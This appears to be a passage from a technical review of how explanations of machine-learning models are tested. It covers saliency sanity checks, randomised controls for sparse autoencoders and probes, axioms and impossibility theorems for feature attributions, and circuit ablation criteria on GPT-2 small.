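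The choice of removal method mattered most in a few cases. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. For attention, switching from deletion to infill moved 5 of 28 combinations across that threshold. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, from 86.4% to 42.6%, while Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset stayed at about 77%. On long film reviews, infill usually gave the higher figure, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves text very unlike a review. But infill can add evidence through the borrowed words, and the list of banned words contained no topic words for the news dataset.

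Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether rationales that agree with people do better on the test. On e-SNLI, they compared each rationale's overlap with the human marks to its win rate, for three models and both attribution methods. All six correlations were within 0.04 of zero. Each used 351 to 493 texts, enough to detect a strong correlation but possibly not one below about 0.14. The result comes from one dataset with unusual rules for annotators, who could mark words in only one of the two sentences when the pair was neutral. Nobody has yet shown whether the correlation is also near zero on longer texts with freer marking, such as the film reviews.

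## Would the method give the same explanation for an untrained model?

ICE tests an explanation by replacing the rationale with random words, but researchers can also keep the explanation method and replace the model with an untrained one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps are feature attributions drawn as heat maps over an image. The researchers had noticed that some popular saliency maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector has no access to the classifier, so a map that resembles its output may not depend much on the classifier either.

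For the toy pneumonia classifier, the control would replace the learned weights (0.85 for the stamp and 0.05 for the opacity) with random ones, such as 0.20 and 0.60. The faithful attribution would change to match the new weights, but a method that outlines the lungs on every X-ray would produce the same map, which shows that the map does not depend on the learned weights.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

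Adebayo and colleagues ran two versions of the control, on a large network trained on ImageNet and on small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

- **Random weights.** Compute a map for the trained network. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again. Continue down through the network until no trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, with similar results.
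- **Shuffled labels.** Assign the training labels to the images at random, and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. It can do this only by memorising, so on new images it does no better than guessing. Compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

They measured how similar two maps were with a rank correlation of the pixel scores, once with the plus and minus signs and once without. On ImageNet they also used two measures from image processing, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and one that compares the directions of the edges in them.

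| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The map changes | The map changes substantially |
| GradCAM, a coarse map made from the last convolutional layer | The map changes | The map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | The signs change almost at once, but the object stays visible | The signs change, but the object stays visible |
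| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still marks most of the digit |

The output of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps, also stayed almost the same when the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail this test can't help with tasks such as debugging a model, because the results have to depend on the model.

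The mixed result for Integrated Gradients comes from its formula, which multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, that difference is 0 for the background pixels, so their scores are 0 whatever the weights. A digit pixel of 0.9 might score 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 in the trained network and 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45 in a random one. The signs differ, but the digit is visible in both maps if only the absolute values are plotted.

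### A harder task can reverse the result

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the task. In a picture that contains only a digit, an untrained network also responds mainly to the digit, so the correct maps for the trained and untrained networks could look alike. They therefore built tasks in which a network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each picture had a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to identify the digit while another learned to identify the shape. In another, photographs from two groups of categories appeared side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first group determined the label.

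On these tasks, Guided Backprop marked the relevant object, and its maps differed visibly from those for an untrained network. It also produced different maps for the digit and shape networks, although both were trained on the same kind of pictures. This is good evidence that Guided Backprop can reflect what a network learned. Yona and Greenfeld relied on example maps and did not report similarity scores. They agree that nobody should use a method that is independent of the model, but think the control may be too weak to choose between methods, since plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise treats a failure as specific to one combination of method, network and task.

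### Noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the similarity measure favours noisy maps. One factor in SSIM, for matching patches A and B of two maps, is

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.001. If the patches share much of their pattern, with a covariance of 0.03, the factor is 0.061 / 0.081 = 0.75. If the covariance is zero, it is 0.001 / 0.081 = 0.01. Lower similarity counts as better here, so a program that ignores the model and prints random dots gets an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they did so well. Binder and colleagues also point out that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs.

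Their other objection is that when the upper layers are randomised first, the lower layers are still trained and determine what the random layers can respond to. In one photograph, a trained network's lower layers responded little to the surface of a lake, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. In one such network, the output scores still correlated with the original ones after Binder and colleagues randomised a layer, so a faithful map should not change completely.

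They raised these objections because the control's results conflicted with those of a deletion test that replaced image patches with blurred copies. Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation, which some of them had helped to develop, did clearly better on that test than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

Both results can be right, because edges usually outline objects and most classifiers use objects. A map of edges can therefore mark pixels that matter without containing any information about the particular classifier. In the ROAR experiments, the edge filter beat plain gradients on all three datasets. A good deletion score doesn't show that a method depends on the model, so the randomisation control is still needed.

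The argument about lower layers applies only while some trained layers remain. In the ImageNet experiment, the Guided Backprop maps stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random. A reader therefore can't use such a map to find out what the network learned, even when the map happens to be correct. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because random dots pass too.

### Autoencoders trained on untrained language models

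The same control applies to methods that explain a model's internal signals, or activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which can be active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, and they usually have a language model describe the texts that activate it.

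Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three untrained versions:

- the model's actual starting weights, before any training
- random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones
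- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment at the input

They also ran a noise control, in which a trained model received new random numbers every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. For 100 latents per autoencoder, they scored how well a written description helped another language model recognise the text that activated the latent. The noise control scored near chance, while the untrained models scored much closer to the trained ones, with overlapping scores in the largest model. The gap between trained and untrained models was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer models.

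Many latents in the untrained models responded to a single word. One was active on "trainers", whether the word referred to tennis coaches or running shoes. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different words. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the concepts became more abstract, while the latents of untrained models stayed specific to one or a few words. Such latents get good scores because a description like "the word *trainers*" is easy to write and to check. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has this structure, since each word is rare and distinct, and that random layers preserve or even sharpen it. Their experiments with small artificial networks support both possibilities but don't settle which matters more.

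In the saliency experiments, the explanation stayed the same when the model changed, whereas here the explanations changed and only their score stayed about the same. The result is therefore evidence against using the score as proof that a model has learned a computation. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in untrained ones.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

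In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed the control by keeping the trained language model and making part of the autoencoder random. Each latent has a pattern that activates it and a direction that it adds to the rebuilt activations. The researchers fixed the patterns at random values in one version and the directions in another, and trained the rest. In a third, each direction could turn by at most about 37 degrees from its random start during training.

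| Test | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Scores of the written descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random autoencoders still trained on 500 million tokens, so they are a much tougher comparison than an autoencoder with no training. The near ties show that these four tests barely distinguish a learned set of directions from a mostly random one. Rebuilding activations well is also weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four designs of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of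 the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Dead salmon and false positives

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many places at once. Without that correction, 10,000 tests on pure noise with a 5% threshold produce about 500 apparent discoveries.

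Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on AI models has the same problem, and they collected examples of false positives from most of its methods.

| Method | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Some maps still look plausible after the weights become random |
| Probes, small classifiers that predict a property from activations | They can be highly accurate on activations from random networks |
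| Sparse autoencoders | Their latents look interpretable in random language models |
| Circuit discovery | Small networks, including random ones, can have many incompatible circuits for one behaviour |
| Causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm | It can match an algorithm to a random network |

They propose a statistical test for such cases. Apply the same method to many randomised networks, score each result, and compute

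p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of randomised networks)

If 7 of 100 randomised networks match the trained network's score, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08. Researchers had already begun to run hypothesis tests of this kind on circuits.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on BERT, a language model, with probes that predicted whether a film review was positive. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still gives "boring" a consistent representation, so a probe can learn that the word goes with bad reviews. The result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle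 layers did better than probes on the random copies.

The result also depends on which parts of the model are randomised. In a test of whether a Pythia model represents the locations of places, Méloux and colleagues randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. A probe could predict about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone. The comparison therefore measured what the later layers added, which was modest but clear by the final layers. If they had randomised the embeddings too, the comparison would have measured everything the model had learned.

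They claim that comparing against fully random weights eliminates false positives like the one in the dead salmon study. That is too strong, because up to one random network in twenty can still pass a test with a 5% threshold. Testing a dozen layers without correcting for multiple comparisons also repeats the mistake that the salmon study demonstrated.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

Some false positives are harder to remove because several explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose treating an explanation as an estimate, made from limited data, of a simpler model that answers questions about the network. Researchers would state which questions it should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error:

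average error = mean over the questions of D(network's answer, explanation's answer)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers would also report the remaining error, the uncertainty, and comparisons with explicit alternatives such as random or partly trained networks. They can still choose questions that favour their own explanation, but readers would be able to see the choice.

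A tiny network shows why the questions matter. It copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation includes only A and treats B as 0, and another includes only B and treats A as 0. Both predict every output correctly, so a comparison with random networks can't decide between them. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the explanation with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation with only A, leaving only the explanation with both units.

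In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers who can't distinguish them report every explanation that fits equally well.

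## What can axioms guarantee about feature attributions, and what can theorems rule out?

Removing features, retraining and randomising weights are experiments on particular models. Some researchers instead state axioms, which are properties that any good attribution method should have, and prove which methods satisfy them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, did this because they could not think of an experiment that would separate errors caused by the altered inputs, a flawed model and a flawed attribution method. A proof avoids this problem, but it guarantees only the properties stated in the axioms.

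### The axioms

An attribution method compares the model's output F(x) for an input x with its output F(x′) for a baseline x′. The main axioms are:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A second part requires a zero attribution for any feature that never affects the output.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however their layers are built.
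- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness alone does not guarantee that an attribution is faithful. The toy pneumonia classifier gives 0.95 to an X-ray with the stamp and a cloudy lung, and 0.05 to a baseline image with neither, so the attributions must add up to 0.90. Both the faithful attribution (0.85 for the stamp, 0.05 for the lung) and the plausible one (0.05 for the stamp, 0.85 for the lung) meet this requirement.

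The axioms together rule out the plausible attribution. By linearity, a researcher can attribute the stamp and lung parts of the score separately and add the results. The lung has no effect on the stamp part, so it gets zero credit there, and completeness then gives the stamp 0.85. The same reasoning gives the lung 0.05. Every method that satisfies these axioms gives the faithful answer here, and all such methods agree on any model that adds up separate effects of its features.

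Plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom. Suppose a model returns x up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger x. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at 2, so the gradient is zero and x gets no credit. Guided Backprop fails for a similar reason. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid this problem by using a baseline. But they work backwards layer by layer, and Sundararajan and colleagues show that their results can depend on how the layers are built, which violates implementation invariance.

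Whether that is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Implementation invariance is a strict form of Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption, limited to models that agree on every possible input. Two networks can compute the same function by different internal steps, and a method that satisfies the axiom must give both the same attributions. Those attributions can be faithful to how the output depends on the input, but they can't reveal which steps the network used.

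### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to satisfy all of these axioms. For feature i, the attribution is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral averages the gradient for feature i along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). The method then multiplies this average by the change in the feature. In the example that levels off at 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The feature changes by 2, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in output. Completeness holds because adding up slopes along a path always gives the total change. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

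A curved path from baseline to input would also give complete attributions, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always treats two features alike when swapping them leaves the function unchanged. Axioms can single out a method in this way. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), a set of axioms characterises a method if no other method satisfies all of them.

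The proof covers only methods that follow a single route, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several routes can satisfy the same axioms. Their example is a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between these points, along which the first input is always the smaller one, so it gives that input all the credit. Another method switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever input is switched second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

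### Shapley values and the meaning of absence

Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of the SHAP method. For M features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The factor in front is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i. With 20 features there are about a million sets, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

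Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of scores satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is completeness with the average prediction as the starting point. Missingness means that absent features get a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score doesn't fall.

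The proof assumes a definition of v(S), and a different definition can give different attributions. In the toy classifier, suppose half of the X-rays have both a stamp and a cloudy lung and the other half have neither. The average score is 0.50, so the attributions for the X-ray with both must add up to 0.45.

| How v(S) treats an unknown feature | Stamp | Lung |
|---|---|---|
| Draws it at random, ignoring the known feature | 0.425 | 0.025 |
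| Infers it from the known feature | 0.225 | 0.225 |

In the second row, the lung and the stamp always appear together, so knowing one is as good as knowing the other. The lung would therefore get half of the credit even if its weight in the model were zero. Both rows are Shapley values, but only the first reflects what the classifier computes. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the second version, but offer the first as an approximation that is easier to compute.

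### What a zero attribution leaves open

Even with an agreed baseline, a complete attribution may not answer the user's question. For a model F with a single feature t, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness fixes the attribution at F(1) − F(0).

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t(1 − t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 (falling) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (flat) |
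| t(t − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 (rising) |

Suppose the output is a loan applicant's score and the applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower t. The right advice is different for each model, but the attribution and the score are always 0.

A feature can also have a positive attribution when increasing it slightly would lower the output. If the function stays t(1 − t) for values of t above 0.5 but is changed below 0.5 so that the output at 0 is −1, the attribution becomes 0 − (−1) = 1, although the function is still falling at the input. The attribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the applicant's situation.

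### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalized this kind of example into a theorem. They treat reading an attribution as a statistical test, in which the user decides between two claims about the model near an input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it". A rule picks one of the claims using only the attributions, possibly with some randomness.

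Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is its chance of being right about a rising model, in the worst case over all the rising models under consideration. Sensitivity, which here has nothing to do with the axiom, is the same for falling models. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "falling" scores 0 and 1. Guessing without looking at the model always gives a total of 1. The theorem is that for any complete and linear attribution method, and any rule,

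specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof uses a rising model and a falling model with the same attributions, as in the table above. The attributions can match because linearity reduces the problem to one feature, and completeness then fixes that feature's attribution from the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, whatever the model does near the input. If a rule answers "falling" 70% of the time given those attributions, it is right about the falling model 70% of the time and about the rising model 30% of the time, so the two rates add up to 1.

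The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about. An all-black baseline image usually qualifies.
- The models under consideration include ones that behave in the specified way near the input and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models don't.

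Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means telling people how to change a feature to get a better result. The other is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that shouldn't affect the diagnosis. A user can't reliably tell from complete and linear attributions alone which way to move a feature or whether the output responds to it.

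The theorem concerns what users can infer from feature attributions that satisfy two axioms, completeness and linearity. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both, although Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise researchers who concluded that clinical-trial eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's results. The theorem doesn't directly cover this case, because it is about features with a range of values and a criterion is either applied or dropped. The conclusion is still unsafe. A Shapley value is an average, so a criterion that improves the result alongside some criteria and worsens it alongside others can average out to zero.

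### Does the problem occur in trained networks?

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often trained models have this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that it is common.

One calculation covers models of the form axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, where a is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. For a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of these models.

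The other is a set of experiments on five tabular datasets, including wine and credit approvals, and three datasets of small images. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset. For 20 test examples, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and measured how the model's output changed. Then they tested whether attributions could identify when raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and when the output was unusually responsive to the feature.

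SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tasks with tabular data but failed on others. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The image result is weaker evidence against heat maps, because each feature was a single pixel. A method could be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still highlight a whole stamp in the image.

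Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can correctly answer questions about small enough changes to the input, where complete and linear methods may not. How small the change must be depends on the model, because a function can be flat at the input and rise steeply a thousandth of a unit away.

### Running the model instead

If the question is what happens when a feature changes, the user can change it and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes to detect whether the output responds to a feature. Let δ be the size of the range to check, ε the smallest change in output that matters, and L the fastest rate at which the output can change. The user tries n random values in the range and concludes that the model responds if the output ever moves. This never raises a false alarm, and the chance of detecting a real response is at least

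1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a detection rate of 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels of a watermark would require about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

That many model runs are needed to cover every combination of small changes to the ten pixels. An auditor who only wants to know whether the classifier reacts to the stamp's presence can paint it out and run the model once, as in the deletion test. Random sampling also requires a value for L, which developers of large networks may not know.

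### Eight methods, eight neighbourhoods

This doesn't mean that Integrated Gradients miscalculates. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the complex model in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs make up the neighbourhood and in whether the linear model has to match the complex model's outputs or its gradients.

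| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The input with vanishingly small random noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | The input with random noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs | The input with random noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by factors very close to 1 | Gradients |
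| LIME | The input with features removed, mostly a few at a time | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP, a way to estimate SHAP values | The input with features removed, weighted to give Shapley values | Outputs |
| Occlusion | The input with single features removed | Outputs |

For the model t(1 − t) at t = 1, the gradient is −1, the slope at the input. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 0, the average slope between 0 and 1. Both values are correct. The applicant asking for advice needs the slope near the input, so the 0 misleads only if someone reads it as that slope.

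Han and colleagues prove that if a linear model fits a complex model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its error is at least as large as the gap between the complex model and the class of linear models. If the complex model is linear, the gap is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. They therefore recommend choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model were linear. Passing this minimum requirement is no evidence that the method describes a deep network well.

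Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, similarly proves that any kind of explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. A local explanation can still be both simple and accurate in its own region. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is more troubling for users because the failure can occur at exactly the input they asked about.

### When does an explanation add information?

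Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They first considered all the functions the model might be that give the known output for the input, then only those that would also produce the same explanation. They called the explanation informative if the second set is less complex than the first, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels.

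This definition excludes explanations that other criteria accept. A program that "explains" a score of 0.95 by reporting that the score is 0.95 depends entirely on the model and is never wrong, but it rules out nothing. An explanation that someone makes up without looking at the model also rules out nothing.

Gradients show how much the result depends on what the user already knows about the model. If the user knows that the model is linear, its output and gradient at the input determine the whole function. If the model is linear apart from tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient may describe only a wiggle. The proof takes a function that fits a set of random labels and changes it only in a tiny region around the input, so that it has the required gradient there. The changed function still fits the labels, so knowing the gradient doesn't make the set of possible functions any less complex.

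| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with small gradients and little curvature |
| SHAP values | Any decision tree | A shallow decision tree |
| Anchor, a rule that nearly always preserves the prediction | Any decision tree | A shallow decision tree |
| Counterfactual, a similar input with a different result | Any differentiable function | A function whose output can't change faster than a known rate |

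Günther and colleagues conclude that these methods provide no "tangible information" about complex models, which is true in their sense of information about the function as a whole. This is consistent with the finding that gradients can answer questions about very small changes, because an exact fact about one point adds almost nothing to their measure. The result also assumes that any differentiable function could be the model. Training may favour much smoother functions, but users can benefit from that only if someone has shown it.

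Developers could supply the missing knowledge by disclosing a limit on how fast the output changes, or by guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by some automated decisions a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate under this article without such additions. They analyze tabular data and leave image classifiers to future work.

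### Correlated features and retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examined what happens when several models are equally good. They are independent researchers, and they checked their proofs with a computer program. They consider three properties of a ranking of features:

- It is faithful if it matches the order of the attribution scores in a given model.
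- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it decides which of any two features ranks higher. This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

Suppose a lender's model can use either income or the debt-to-income ratio, and the two are strongly correlated. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces a model that relies more on the ratio. A stable and complete ranking has to put the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

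The proof assumes only that training can produce both orders. If the features are interchangeable and the training procedure treats them alike, each order is equally likely, and two runs disagree half the time. Income and the debt ratio aren't interchangeable, so for them half is an upper limit. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

They propose averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the average doesn't separate two features. This suits questions about the data or the training procedure, but it can give the wrong answer about a single deployed model, which may rely heavily on income even if the retrained models don't. An applicant rejected by the deployed model needs an explanation that is faithful to it, even if the average is more stable.

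The theorem also takes each model's attribution scores as given. If those scores are SHAP values, Bilodeau and colleagues' result still applies to each of them, and averaging the scores doesn't remove the problem.

### Which uses survive

The theorems leave several uses of attributions intact, provided that the method fits the question.

| Question | What can answer it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
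| How does the difference between this output and a reference output divide among the features? | Integrated Gradients or Shapley values | The user accepts the baseline and the definition of absence |
| How much does each feature count for every input? | The weights, which several attribution methods recover | The model is linear |
| What happens if a feature changes very slightly? | The gradient | The model is known to be smooth near the input |
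| What happens if a feature takes a particular new value? | Running the model with that value | There aren't too many combinations to try |
| Which features do models trained on these data tend to use? | Scores averaged over retrained models | Ties are acceptable |

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that completeness is useful when people care about the number itself, such as an insurance premium. Suppose a premium is 300 euros above the average, and the Shapley values assign 180 to the car and 120 to the customer's annual mileage, which together account for the full 300. These attributions don't show that driving less would save 120 euros, or even that it would lower the premium. The insurer can check this by running the model again with a lower mileage.

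## How is a claimed circuit inside a model tested?

Researchers can change the signals inside a model as well as its input. In ablation, they overwrite the signal that one component sends to the others and see how the output changes. This is the main way to test whether a circuit carries out the behaviour claimed for it.

### From removing words to removing components

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of units that processes each position separately. Every component reads a running total and adds its own output to it, so later components can use the output of any earlier one. Researchers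 therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and possible connections as edges. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs and, by the count in *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), roughly 32,000 edges.

The two basic experiments on a circuit resemble the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests of a highlighted passage. The first ablates everything outside the circuit, and the second ablates the circuit itself. Unlike in the passage tests, the model reads ordinary sentences, but its remaining components may receive signals they never get in a normal run, as in Zhang and McMillan's test with switched-off channels.

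Barez and colleagues trace research on circuits to Olah and colleagues, who in 2020 described networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. In 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, proposed three criteria for testing a claimed circuit, and Chan and colleagues introduced a more demanding test called causal scrubbing.

| Year | Explanation | Test |
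|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Heat maps over images | Samek and colleagues hide the top-ranked squares and record the drop in score |
| 2018 | Heat maps over images | Adebayo and colleagues replace the trained weights with random ones |
| 2019 | Attention weights | Jain and Wallace substitute other weights and check whether the output changes |
| 2019 | Highlighted passages | DeYoung and colleagues remove the passage, or keep nothing else |
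| 2022 | Circuits | Wang and colleagues ablate parts of the circuit and everything outside it |
| 2022 | Hypotheses about what each component computes | Chan and colleagues swap in signals that should make no difference |

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The researchers subtracted the other name's logit from the correct name's. Over 100,000 sentences this difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

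The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups, which together carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use that information to direct the attention of a group called name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its signal with the average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. They had found that setting signals to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a signal's usual level. The average keeps what the sentences share, such as grammar, and removes what varies, such as which name to choose. So the circuit can explain how the model picks between two names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

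They also left all the MLPs intact in every experiment. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore only the attention part of the mechanism, and their scores depend on MLPs that nobody has explained.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(M) be the average logit difference for the whole model M, and F(C) the average when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. Wang and colleagues require three things of a circuit:

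- **Faithfulness.** The circuit performs like the whole model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness.** The circuit contains every component that the model uses for the behaviour. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small.
- **Minimality.** The circuit contains nothing superfluous. For every component v, there is some subset K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance substantially.

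The subsets matter when components are redundant. Suppose a model uses two heads, A and B, and either one is enough for a score of 4.0. With both ablated, the score is 0. A circuit that contains only A scores 4.0, so it is perfectly faithful even though it leaves out B. A researcher can expose the omission by choosing A as the subset K and ablating it in both the circuit and the model. The circuit then drops to 0, while the model still scores 4.0 because of B.

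The circuit that contains both heads is complete. It is also minimal, because removing A when B is already ablated lowers the score from 4.0 to 0, and the same is true of removing B when A is already ablated. A test that removed one head at a time would reject both, since removing either head alone changes nothing.

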